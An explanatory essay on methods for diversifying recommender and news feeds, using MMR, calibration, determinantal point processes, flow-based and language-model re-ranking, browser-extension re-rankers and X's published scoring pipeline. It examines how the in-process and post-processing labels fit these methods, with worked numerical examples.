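Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a greedy rule for search engines, whose top results often repeat each other. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) rewards each remaining candidate for its relevance and penalizes it for its similarity to the closest item already chosen:

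$$\text{next item} = \arg\max_{i \in C \setminus S} \Big[ \lambda \, s(u,i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j) \Big]$$

In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies relevance, so a lower $\lambda$ means a stronger intervention. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule reproduces the ordinary ranking.

Suppose a news feed has three places and five candidates. Two items on the same side have a similarity of 1, a left-leaning and a right-leaning item have a similarity of 0, and the centrist item has a similarity of 0.5 to all the others. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the candidates score as follows in each round, with the winner in bold:

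| Item | Leaning | Relevance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.90 | **0.630** | | |
| B | left | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.295 | **0.295** |
| C | left | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| D | right | 0.60 | 0.420 | **0.420** | |
| E | centre | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

D takes second place because it has no penalty. In the third round, B has the full penalty for its similarity to A but is relevant enough to beat E. The user sees A, D and B. Their total relevance is 2.35, compared with 2.55 for A, B and C, a drop of about 8%.

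The list changes in jumps as $\lambda$ varies, so an engineer who lowers the weight gradually may see no effect for a while and then a large one. Any value between about 0.59 and 0.83 gives the same three items, although D moves down to third place above 0.8. Below 0.59, E replaces B, and total relevance falls to 2.0.

If all the candidates lean left, no weight changes the mix, because after the first pick every remaining candidate has the same penalty and the rule ranks them by relevance alone. An even simpler method is for a news site to swap an article from an over-represented group for a similar one from an under-represented group, but Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that a suitable substitute may likewise be unavailable.

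The choice of similarity measure matters at least as much as the weight. For summaries, Carbonell and Goldstein used cosine similarity, which in its usual form compares the words in two texts. Posts for and against the congestion charge share most of their vocabulary, so by this measure they could count as near-duplicates. MMR would then rank the opposing post below one about football.

Reiter-Haas and Lex use a small example to show how the measured diversity of a list depends on which aspects of the articles are compared. They describe each article by its topic (climate or immigration) and its frame (health, culture, security or economy), and weight the two equally. Four articles on one topic with four different frames have a diversity of 0.42, while four articles that cover both topics but share a frame have a diversity of 0.33. Measuring only topics would give the first list a diversity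 of zero.

In the original test of MMR, only five undergraduates searched a document collection with and without it, and four chose MMR for a final search task. The students tended to prefer MMR for finding their way around a subject and the ordinary ranking for looking closely at one part of it. Carbonell and Goldstein therefore suggest that users start a search with $\lambda = 0.3$ and move to 0.7 once they know what they are looking for. This advice suits someone with a question, but it is less clear what it implies for someone scrolling through a feed.

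### Calibration

MMR's penalty does not depend on how varied a user's interests are. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) proposed matching the list to the proportions of those interests. Someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romance and 30% action.

An accurate recommender will often fail to do this. If it knows only the user's genre preferences, its best strategy is to recommend romance every time, which is right 70% of the time, whereas mixing the genres 70 to 30 would be right only 58% of the time. Knowing which films are popular may not help. In MovieLens data, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen from that genre as the tenth romance film was to be chosen from among romances. But this user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. The user is therefore more likely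 to watch the tenth romance film than the top action film, so the top ten contains no action.

Steck's re-ranker chooses the set that maximizes

$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{i \in S} s(u,i) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{g} p(g|u) \log \frac{p(g|u)}{\tilde{q}(g|S)}$$

where $p(g|u)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the user's history and $\tilde{q}(g|S)$ is its share in the list, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero when the user has watched the genre. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the shares match, and it is especially sensitive to small interests. Giving 1% of the list to a genre that makes up 2% of the history counts as a bigger error than giving 49% to one that makes up 50%. In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies calibration, the opposite of its role in MMR.

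The re-ranker fills the list greedily. The first action film improves the match more than the fifth does, and Steck used these diminishing returns to show that the greedy list reaches at least 63% of the best possible value on a closely related objective.

Steck tested the method on about 10 million film views by 140,000 MovieLens users. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergence in the top ten fell by 60%, from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall, the share of a user's hidden views that the list recovered, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the divergence fell to 0.054, but recall fell to 0.090. Documentaries made up about 3% of what the worst-served tenth of users had watched, but almost none appeared in their top 50 before re-ranking.

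Short lists are hard to calibrate. In *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, Kaya and Bridge (2019) use the example of a user whose interests divide 60%, 30% and 10% and a list of five films. Each film makes up 20% of the list, so the 10% interest gets either nothing or twice its share.

As a remedy for filter bubbles, calibration has an obvious weakness, which Steck points out. A user whose history is 90% against the congestion charge gets a list that is 90% against it. Calibration can stop the recommender from turning 90% into 100%, and so may slow the feedback loop, but it does nothing to bring the 90% down. Steck therefore recommends mixing the target with a broader distribution $p_0$, such as equal shares or the average over all users:

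$$\bar{p}(g|u) = \beta \, p_0(g) + (1-\beta)\, p(g|u)$$

With equal shares for the two sides and $\beta = 0.25$, this user's target moves from 90–10 to 80–20. Steck calls the mixing important in practice but left it out of the experiments for simplicity, so the figures above reflect calibration to the past alone.

Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, objects to letting past behaviour decide how much variety a person gets, because someone in a filter bubble gives no sign of wanting any. Logé instead proposes a minimum level of diversity for every user. The algorithm removes the item most similar to the rest of the list. It then adds the item least similar to those left, choosing only from items whose predicted rating is above a floor. If this selects the item it just removed, the algorithm puts that item back and lowers the floor. It repeats these steps until the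 list reaches the minimum diversity.

The floor starts at the lowest predicted rating in the list. Barring ties, no item outside the top $K$ has a predicted rating that high, so the first swap always fails and the floor has to be lowered. Logé measures the distance between items using the numbers that matrix factorization learns for each one, which may or may not correspond to viewpoint. The method is a proposal, and Logé lists choosing the minimum and measuring the loss of accuracy among the next steps.

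### Scoring the set as a whole

MMR compares a candidate only with its nearest neighbour on the list. A determinantal point process, a model that physicists first used for particles that repel each other, assigns a probability to the whole set. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, build a table with the entries

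$$L_{ij} = r_i \, r_j \, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of item $i$. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items. For two items, the determinant is $r_1^2 r_2^2 (1 - \mathrm{sim}^2)$, which is large when both are relevant and they are unlike each other.

If items A and B from the news feed had a similarity of 0.8, their determinant would be $0.81 \times 0.7225 \times 0.36 \approx 0.21$. A and D have a similarity of 0 and a determinant of $0.81 \times 0.36 \approx 0.29$, so the more varied pair would rank higher. If the similarity of A and B were 0.6, their determinant would be about 0.37 and they would rank higher instead. At the original similarity of 1, any list with two left-leaning items has a determinant of zero.

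With three or more items, the determinant also detects redundancy that pairwise comparison does not. Suppose one post is about cycling, another is about parking, and a third is about both equally. The third has a similarity of about 0.7 to each of the others, so MMR penalizes it only partially. The determinant for all three is zero because the third post is a combination of the first two.

That makes sense for topics, but it can go wrong for viewpoints. If the two directions represent arguments for and against the congestion charge, a post that weighs both would count as completely redundant alongside one post from each side, even though many people would consider it the most useful of the three.

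Chen and colleagues add a weight $\theta$ that multiplies relevance:

$$\theta \sum_{i \in S} r_i + (1-\theta) \log \det(\mathrm{sim}_S)$$

Finding the best set exactly is again too hard, and even the greedy method used to be slow because it had to compute a new determinant for every candidate at every step. Chen and colleagues update the previous result instead, which gives the same list about 100 times faster than an earlier exact method. Their method can also compare candidates with only the last few items, which suits a feed that users scroll through and never see all at once. On public data sets, it balanced relevance and diversity better than its competitors, and an online test with real users confirmed this. However, the method was designed to help people discover new items, and none of these tests measured political viewpoint.

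### Sharing out exposure across users

A re-ranker that handles one user at a time cannot control how often an item appears across the platform. In *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, Antikacioglu and Ravi discuss recommenders that learn from past ratings and favour popular products, a tendency they link to echo chambers.

Flow-based re-ranking models recommendations as flow through a network that links each user to candidate items. Each user receives $K$ recommendations, and each link has a penalty that is lower when the predicted rating is higher. Each item also has a target for how many users should see it, and missing the target adds to the total penalty. Standard algorithms then choose the recommendations for all users together to minimize that total.

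Suppose three readers are each shown one article, and the base recommender scores a popular article at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for them and a little-known one at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Ranking by score alone would give everyone the popular article. If the little-known article has a target of one reader, the solution that loses the least relevance shows it to the first reader, which lowers total relevance from 2.6 to 2.5. Showing it to the third reader instead would lower the total by 0.5.

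The same logic limits the method's use against filter bubbles. It is easiest to place a little-known article with someone who would probably like it anyway. An obscure blog against the congestion charge will tend to go to opponents of the charge, so exposure across the platform becomes more even while each person's feed stays one-sided. Chen and colleagues also distinguish promoting rarely seen items across a whole system from making each list varied. To widen individual feeds, a flow-based system would need targets for each user as well as each item.

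### Replacing links between videos

Video sites show a list of what to watch next with each video, and someone who keeps following these lists may watch many extreme videos in a row. In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to shorten these runs by changing a few links in the lists.

They label every video as harmful or neutral and model a viewer as clicking links at random, with higher-placed links more likely. A harmful video's segregation score is the expected number of clicks before the viewer reaches a neutral one:

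$$z_v = 1 + \sum_{w\ \text{harmful}} p_{vw}\, z_w$$

Here $p_{vw}$ is the probability of clicking from video $v$ to video $w$. The goal is to minimize the highest score on the site with $k$ replacements. Each replacement swaps a harmful video for a neutral one at the same rank. To preserve relevance, every list must keep at least a set fraction of its original nDCG.

In a small example, three harmful videos, X, Y and Z, have two equally likely links each. X links to Y and Z, Y links to X and Z, and Z links to X and a neutral video. The scores are 6 for X and Y and 4 for Z. If the site replaces X's link to Y with a link to a neutral video, the scores fall to 2 for X, 3 for Y and 2 for Z, which halves the highest score. Replacing X's link to Z instead would reduce the highest score only to 3.6.

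Finding the best combination of replacements is infeasible on a real site. Fabbri and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is guaranteeing a result within some fixed factor of the best. The best single replacement is much easier to find, so their algorithm makes that replacement, updates the scores and repeats. On one video dataset and one news dataset, the algorithm reduced segregation more than existing methods did.

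These results are for simulated viewers who choose videos by position rather than content. Someone looking for extreme videos may skip the neutral replacement and click on the next harmful one, which would make the real effect smaller. The method also depends heavily on the labels, because it counts a video wrongly marked as neutral as a way out of harmful content.

### Adding without re-ranking

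A platform can also leave the order of posts unchanged and attach something to individual posts, such as a counter-argument. The software identifies what the post claims, searches a collection of texts on the same subject from the other side, and displays the one that best answers the claim. Finding a text that answers the claim is harder than finding one that takes the other side. If a post argues that a congestion charge will ruin small shops, an article praising cleaner air takes the other side but doesn't address the point, while figures on shop takings before and after a similar charge would address it.

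*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running experiments on live feeds, mentions lighter additions of the same kind, such as a warning that a post uses hostile language or labels like X's Community Notes, which add context written by users.

Such additions do not reduce relevance as the set-selection objective measures it, because every recommended post keeps its position, but they do take up space and attention. In an echo chamber as Nguyen defines it, a rebuttal that the platform attaches to a friend's post could also confirm members' distrust of outsiders.

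### Re-ranking with language models

Several of the methods above require a label for which side each new post is on. Language models can now supply these labels by reading the text, and they can also score qualities that had no labels before. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

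A language model can also do the re-ranking itself. It receives the list and an instruction such as "put a fair mix of views near the top", and returns a new order. In principle, it can take the whole list into account and follow aims that nobody has turned into a formula. But *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera et al., 2026) describes the approach as computationally demanding, opaque, or both. The model has to run again for every user and every visit, whereas a label can be made once and reused for everyone who might see the post. MMR needs only a few thousand simple calculations, and an engineer can trace exactly why D came second.

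Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues therefore use the language model only to label items in advance. Their re-ranker, RankAid, is for people at risk of suicide, whom an ordinary recommender may keep supplying with despairing content. It adjusts each score separately:

$$\text{new score} = \max\big(0,\; s(u,i) - \alpha\, v_u\, \rho_i + \beta\, v_u\, \tau_i\big)$$

where $v_u$ is the user's current vulnerability, and $\rho_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the language model's ratings of how harmful and how comforting the item is, all between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, take a bleak film with a relevance of 0.8, a risk of 0.9 and a comfort value of 0.1. For a user in acute crisis its score falls to 0.64. A comedy with a relevance of 0.6, a risk of 0.1 and a comfort value of 0.8 rises to 0.74 and overtakes it. For a user with $v_u = 0$, nothing changes.

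In a simulation with MovieLens data, films labelled harmful made up 9.2% of the top ten without the correction. The correction removed them entirely at a vulnerability of 0.56 or more. At maximum vulnerability, nDCG fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call this loss slight. The same language-model ratings guided the re-ranking and measured its success, so the test shows that the formula works as designed, but not whether the films it promotes would help anyone.

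Scoring items one at a time doesn't account for redundancy. If ten posts make the same thoughtful point about the congestion charge, a language model will rate all ten highly, and they will fill the top of the feed. Greedy methods avoid this problem; MMR, for example, would pick one of the ten and then favor posts that differ from it. The two approaches are easy to combine, because the $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ term can use a language model's estimate of each post's viewpoint.

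### Re-ranking from outside the platform

A third-party re-ranker is usually a browser extension, a small program that can change the web pages its user visits.

The guide by Piccardi and colleagues explains how this works on X. When a user opens the feed, the page requests posts from X's server, which sends about 35 at a time. The extension replaces the browser function that handles the server's reply. It holds the reply while a program in the browser or on a separate server scores the posts, then reorders them and passes the rewritten reply to the page. The page displays the posts as if X had sent them in that order, so the like and share buttons still work.

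Speed matters because people begin to give up on a page after about ten seconds. In an experiment on X by the same team, scoring delayed the feed by about three seconds, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned noticing it. The delay came only when the feed first opened, because X loads each later batch while the user is still reading the previous one, which gives the extension time to score posts in the background. The guide recommends giving the control group the same delay, since otherwise the experiment would partly measure the effect of a slower website.

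*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how posts were scored in the experiment. A classifier first picked out the political posts. A language model then checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If a post had at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed, where only someone who kept scrolling would find it. It moved a median of 22 posts per user per day.

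The extension can easily move down posts it has received, but moving posts up is harder because it has no access to the platform's other candidates. Suppose 2% of a user's 500 candidates come from the other political side. The platform's own re-ranker could promote any of those ten posts. A random batch of 35 would contain fewer than one on average, and a batch the platform has chosen for its appeal to this user may well contain none.

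There are ways around this, all somewhat awkward. An extension can imitate scrolling to collect more posts before it shows any, or a server can monitor accounts that tend to publish suitable material. Piccardi and colleagues wanted to increase a second group's exposure to hostile posts, so they borrowed posts from other participants' feeds. A borrowed post may make less sense in another feed, and researchers have to be careful not to expose anything private.

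*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that ran on Facebook, Reddit and X. It sent the top 30 to 50 items to a server, which applied one of five re-rankers. Two of the re-rankers only changed the order, using language-model classifiers that score posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these two also ranked insults and moral outrage lower.

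The other three brought in new material. One replaced posts about politics and social issues with others on those subjects, chosen because a language model predicted that both Republicans and Democrats would find them valuable. Another looked for posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one showing a liberal figure taking a typically conservative position. The last filled up to 15% of the feed with news from 95 outlets of varied political leaning, on topics the user already followed.

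None of this worked in the platforms' mobile apps, where most people use social media. An extension also usually lacks the platform's relevance scores, so it can only estimate the first term of the set-selection objective from the order of the posts, which doesn't show how large the gaps between scores are. It changes the feed only for people who install it, while their friends and the people who write the posts still get the platform's own ranking. If the platform changes its pages or restricts access, the extension stops working until someone repairs it.

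## Cases the distinction sorts badly

A browser extension has no access to the platform's model, so whatever it does to a feed is clearly post-processing. The same change made inside the platform can be called either in-process or post-processing, partly because researchers use "in-process" in at least three senses.

### Three meanings of "in-process"

Alatawi and colleagues describe in-process methods as changing how the recommender works, and give the example of adding a term to its objective function. Wang and colleagues include both changes to the objective and changes to the score that apply only when the trained model is serving a user, so they can class a correction as in-process even if it played no part in training.

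*Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li et al., 2025) defines in-processing by its place in a software pipeline. The paper presents an open-source framework for testing news recommenders that pursue social aims such as political balance. The framework's stages communicate only by passing on files. Pre-processing delivers a pool of articles, in-processing turns the pool into a candidate list, and post-processing re-ranks that list for the reader. Anything that helps make the candidate list counts as in-processing, even splitting the data into training and test sets.

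This lets researchers save one candidate list and try any number of re-rankers on it, but it also makes the choice between "in-processing" and "post-processing" depend on where a step runs. One of the framework's in-processing algorithms picks articles so that political parties get equal exposure. The same rule would be post-processing if an engineer applied it to a neural network's finished list. The D-RDW news recommender's party quotas counted as in-processing because D-RDW belongs to this framework.

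Chitra and Musco's penalty stops a platform from concentrating each user's links on a few like-minded people, and the surveys classify it very differently. Alatawi and colleagues call it in-process, while Wang and colleagues place it outside the recommendation pipeline, among changes to a network's links. Both descriptions are accurate because the penalty is part of an objective that controls links.

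A real platform doesn't set the strength of a link between two users directly. It strengthens the link by showing one user more of the other's posts. It could do this by retraining its model, or by multiplying the finished scores by a different factor for each author. Chitra and Musco's mathematics fits either design, so their method can't be classed as in-process or post-processing until someone implements it.

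### One subtraction, two names

MACR is a method for keeping popular items from crowding out the rest. Wang and colleagues give its score as

$$\hat{y}_{ui}^{\text{debias}} = \hat{y}_{ui} - \gamma \cdot \sigma(\hat{y}_i)$$

where $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the ordinary score of item $i$ for user $u$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is an estimate of how popular the item is with everyone. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that estimate into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ multiplies the popularity penalty.

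Suppose a widely shared post against the congestion charge has a score of 2.0 and a popularity estimate of 2, while a little-known post in favour has a score of 1.6 and an estimate of −1. The squeezed estimates are 0.88 and 0.27. At $\gamma = 1$, the scores become 1.12 and 1.33, so the little-known post ranks first. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.65, the popular post still ranks first.

Wang and colleagues class MACR as in-process. But MACR subtracts from a finished score, as does RankAid, the re-ranker for people at risk of suicide. The subtraction therefore can't be what makes one in-process and the other post-processing.

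The origin of the popularity estimate is a better candidate for drawing the distinction, though the formula doesn't show it. If the estimate is a simple count of past clicks, an engineer can subtract it from the scores of any existing recommender. If the platform trains the estimate and the user–item score together, the estimate can absorb the effect of popularity, so the model learns different values for the user–item score than it would have learned alone. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 would then not recover the old recommender's score.

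### Inside X's feed

X publishes code for its "For You" feed and kept updating it through 2026, so one can look for these boundaries in a working system. *Home Mixer*, a page of documentation from the spring, lists the steps in order. After removing posts such as duplicates, old posts and those by blocked authors, the software runs four scorers in sequence. Phoenix, a neural network, predicts how the user will react to each post. The Weighted Scorer combines these predictions into a single relevance score. The Author Diversity Scorer lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, and the last scorer adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and filters out spam and violent content.

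All four belong to the scoring stage, but only Phoenix makes learned predictions. The others apply rules that an engineer can edit, and the Weighted Scorer is the hardest of them to classify.

The August 2026 release added the weights on the different reactions, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. Mick, a user who follows the releases closely, listed some of them in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December. He reports that a predicted like counts for 0.708 points, and that the weight on a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Two of the changes in between were increases of exactly 10%, which suggests that someone was adjusting a setting by hand. Platforms frequently change the weights in their ranking formulas, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed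 of the 2023 code.

Such a change can reorder a feed even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" for post A, and chances of 4% and 0.01% for post B. If we count only these two reactions and keep the weight on likes at 0.708, A scores 0.028 and B scores 0.024 with the August weight on "not interested", so A ranks higher. With the December weight, A scores 0.015 and B scores 0.023, so B ranks higher.

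Changing the weights X applies to Phoenix's output can count as either in-process or post-processing, depending on where the base recommender ends. If it ends with Phoenix, the weights correct its output, which is post-processing. If it includes the weighted sum, new weights change the scoring function, which is in-process even though no model is retrained. There is no reason in X's code to prefer either boundary.

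According to Mick, X labels posts that fish for replies, and a newer rule is meant to leave the points for predicted replies out of these posts' ranking scores. The rule is hard to classify because it drops one prediction before the software adds up the rest, which changes neither the model nor a finished score. Mick thinks the rule is probably active, but one of its switches is missing from the public code.

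The Author Diversity Scorer is easier to place. *Scoring and Ranking*, another page of documentation, explains that it sorts the posts by their weighted scores and multiplies each by

$$(1 - f)\, d^{\,k} + f$$

where $k$ is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author, $d$ sets how quickly the multiplier falls, and $f$ is its minimum. With $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.2$, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 68% and the third 49%. If one author has posts at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 and another has a single post at 0.70, the single post moves up from fourth place to second.

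This author-based penalty works as a re-ranker, even though it isn't called one. It takes finished scores as input, and its effect on a post depends on the rest of the list, as with maximal marginal relevance. Because it is based only on who wrote each post, it would not penalize ten accounts for making the same case against the congestion charge.

X's rule for accounts the user doesn't follow lowers the scores of their posts. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, by the newsletter writer codepointer, uses a factor of 0.7 as an example, which would reduce a stranger's post from 0.80 to 0.56, below a followed account's post at 0.60. Mick also found a much harsher rule that X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post has more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. Both rules are part of X's own pipeline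 and act after the model has scored the posts, so people who think of post-processing as something added from outside would probably miss them.

X has also experimented with standard post-processing. Machine Learning At Scale found an experimental re-ranker in the May release that uses a determinantal point process to make the list more varied. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the same release added a module that inserts ads into the feed and chooses their positions. Both change what the user sees without changing the model, so a definition by stage puts the diversity re-ranker and the ads module in the same class.

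### Methods that fit no stage

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews methods tested over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users. It sorts most of them into the usual three stages but creates a fourth class, "Add-On", for two studies whose methods add a component to the system instead of changing an existing step.

One of the two studies deals with position bias in an app store. People click on items near the top partly because of their position, so a log of clicks overstates how much they wanted those items. A component to correct this could estimate the effect of position during training and then be switched off when the system serves users. It would still change the model's learned parameters, so it would be in-process by the usual definitions.

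Stoecker and colleagues' example of an "Add-On" is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many randomized futures to estimate where a system is heading. The simulation doesn't affect recommendations unless someone uses its results to alter the data, the model or the list, and the label should describe that alteration. The "Add-On" class therefore seems to mix parts of a recommender with tools for studying one.

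Editing the training data happens before training, but sources classify one such method differently. *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems* (Anand, Yang and Zhao, 2021) describes the method as intervention "at training time", while Wang and colleagues class it as pre-processing. The method begins with a trained model that recommends streamers on the video site Twitch. Anand and colleagues estimate how much each kind of training example helps the model to predict other kinds. They are most interested in examples from viewers with a narrow history who then watched a streamer from a community new to them, meaning a group of streamers with overlapping audiences.

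These examples had an average influence of 0.064 on predictions of the same kind of move, compared with 0.005 between random examples. The plan is to duplicate the examples that help the model make varied recommendations, remove those that make its recommendations narrower, and retrain the model. Anand and colleagues report 40–90% more diversity with a small loss of accuracy.

This method edits data before the final training run, but choosing which examples to edit requires a trained model and its internal calculations. The antidote data for MovieLens had the same requirement, because Rastegarpanah and colleagues had to work out how each fake rating would affect the trained model's predictions. An outsider who could add data but not inspect the model could not carry out either method as designed.

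Generative recommenders pose a different problem because they may leave little output for post-processing to correct. In the generative retrieval that Deldjoo and colleagues describe, a model predicts the identifier of a suitable item piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can produce ten items this way without first scoring a list of several hundred. If it does, a re-ranker can reorder or remove the ten but has no other items to promote.

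Engineers could have the model generate 200 items with their probabilities to restore a candidate list. They could also intervene during generation, such as by blocking further posts against the congestion charge once the list contains five. Blocking changes no learned parameter and takes effect before the list is finished. Wang and colleagues would presumably count it as in-process, since it acts inside the model while the model is serving a user. It would not count under a definition that limits the term to changes to the training objective.

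Deldjoo and colleagues also describe systems that assemble a whole page at once, or that make a new short video for one person. If a system makes a video about the congestion charge to suit a particular viewer, it creates the item and its slant at the same time. The catalogue may contain no opposing version to swap in, so correcting the slant would mean rewriting the video or generating another.

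### How a correction reaches the model

Most of these difficulties can be seen by looking at a system at a single moment. A deeper one develops over time, because users react to the corrected list and their reactions become training data.

Suppose a recommender estimates how often opponents of a congestion charge click on posts in favour of it. It adds 1 click and 100 showings to the logged counts so that a few observations don't change the estimate too much. It has never shown these readers such a post, so its estimate is 1%, and a post needs 3% to make the list. A re-ranker now inserts one such post into each of 1,000 feeds. If the readers click 40 times, the next estimate is 41/1,100, or 3.7%, and posts in favour make the list without the re-ranker. If they click only 5 times, the estimate drops to 0.5%, and the base recommender ranks such posts lower than before.

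In both cases the model has changed even though the platform has only used post-processing. Switching off the re-ranker after the retraining doesn't restore the old recommender. The engineers would need a saved copy of the old parameters to do that.

As Stoecker and colleagues point out, the feedback loop distorts testing as well as training. A re-ranker would therefore also bias the next accuracy test towards lists that resemble its corrected ones. Their review includes post-processing methods tested in such loops, but it doesn't estimate how much of a correction passes into the retrained model.

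How much a post-processing correction affects the model depends on what the platform records. If the platform left reactions to promoted posts out of the training data, the correction would have little direct effect on the model. When a rule demotes a post from second place to thirtieth, the post will get fewer clicks, and a model that ignores position will treat this as a lack of interest. It will then score similar posts lower, the rule will demote them again, and the total effect will be larger than intended.

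Even a third-party re-ranker takes part in this feedback loop, because the platform learns from users' reactions to the re-ranked order. A few thousand users would hardly affect a model trained on millions, but the re-ranker could noticeably change what the platform learns about those users. If the platform records the order it sent instead of the order on the screen, its correction for position bias will also be wrong.

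### Three questions, three tests

The labels "in-process" and "post-processing" each describe what an intervention changes, when it acts, and who could carry it out, and each of these has its own test.

Removing an intervention and rerunning the recommender on the same users and candidates, with no retraining or other changes, tests whether the intervention altered the learned parameters. If the results from before the intervention return, it did not. The test requires a separate recommender underneath the intervention. Informfully's equal-exposure algorithm can itself be the recommender, in which case removing it would leave no recommendation list.

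A researcher can find when an intervention acts by saving the output of every step with and without it and looking for the earliest output that differs. Who could carry it out depends on the least access needed to reproduce its effect, which may be only the delivered feed or may extend to the scores, the model's predictions or its training.

| Intervention | Does removal restore the old recommender? | Earliest output that differs | Least access needed |
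|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in a joint loss | No | Learned parameters | Control of training |
| Chitra and Musco's penalty | Only after the platform resets the links | Link strengths | Control of who sees whom |
| Anand and colleagues' data editing | No | Training data | Data, model internals and retraining |
| MACR, separate popularity estimate | Yes | Final score | Scores and popularity counts |
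| MACR, popularity trained jointly | No | Learned parameters | Control of training |
| Position component used only in training | No | Learned parameters | Control of training |
| X's weight on "not interested" | Yes | Weighted score | Phoenix's predictions |
| X's author rule | Yes | Adjusted score | Scores, or the feed for a rough version |
| Blocking items during generation | Yes | Generated list | Control of the running model |
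| Browser extension | Yes | List on the screen | The feed |

A "yes" in the second column holds only until the next retraining, unless the platform keeps the affected reactions out of its data.

The labels often don't match the table's other columns. X's weight on "not interested" is as easy to reverse as a browser extension, but only X can change it, because nobody else has the predictions that the weight multiplies. Data editing is the earliest intervention in the table, but it needs more access than most of the later ones. MACR has two rows because its label depends on a training detail that the formula doesn't specify.

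Outsiders can run only some of these tests on X. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, X published the scoring weights, the order of the filters and the author rule, but not Phoenix's trained parameters, the live retrieval server or the way it builds a user's history. A researcher can use the published code to see where a rule acts and calculate its effect on a given set of scores, but cannot run X's actual recommender with and without the rule.

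The missing parameters matter more now than they would have a few years ago. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that biases once visible in X's source code are now in the trained model, which has learned from likes, replies and reposts to favour attention-grabbing content. Engineers can't remove this learned preference by deleting a line of code, as they could with an explicit rule.

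## What each kind costs in accuracy

Adding variety to a list usually means dropping items that the base recommender scored higher. Researchers generally expect this to reduce accuracy, and many expect in-process methods to lose less than re-rankers do. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of both kinds, attributes this advantage to the in-process objective function, which balances accuracy against fairness directly. But a loss isn't inevitable, since in the antidote-data experiment a stronger penalty $\gamma$ and a larger model reduced polarization and improved predictions at the same time.

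Applied to diversity, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An in-process method optimizes relevance and diversity together, while post-processing optimizes relevance first and corrects for diversity afterwards.
2. The best result of a joint optimization is at least as good as the best result of a two-step one.
3. Therefore, for the same diversity, an in-process method loses no more accuracy than post-processing, and often less.

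A re-ranker such as maximal marginal relevance (MMR), like an in-process method with a joint loss, weighs relevance against diversity in a single formula. It can't change the relevance predictions that go into the formula. In-process methods can, but many of them don't optimize the diversity of the final list. A re-ranker can count the topics in a list, whereas ordinary training can't use measures that change in jumps, as this count does, so a joint loss usually contains a smoother substitute.

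*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) adds two practical concerns about in-process methods. A model may have trouble learning from a fairness term added to its loss, and a later re-ranking stage may undo what the model did learn. X's feed, for instance, has several such stages after the neural network.

### Which lists each method can reach

The second premise rests on a simple fact about maxima. Let $J$ be the set of lists a joint method can produce, $T$ the set a two-step method can produce, and $V$ the combined value of a list's relevance and diversity. If $T$ lies entirely within $J$, then

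$$\max_{S \in J} V(S) \;\ge\; \max_{S \in T} V(S)$$

because extra options can't lower a maximum. If the two-step method can produce lists that the joint method can't, nothing follows.

Matrix factorization scores each post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose joint training has brought posts for and against the congestion charge to the same average score, and today's 20 candidates are 18 posts against it and 2 in favour. A list of ten will then contain, on average, one post in favour. A re-ranker can include both because it can take into account how few there are among the candidates. The joint method would have to score whole lists to do the same.

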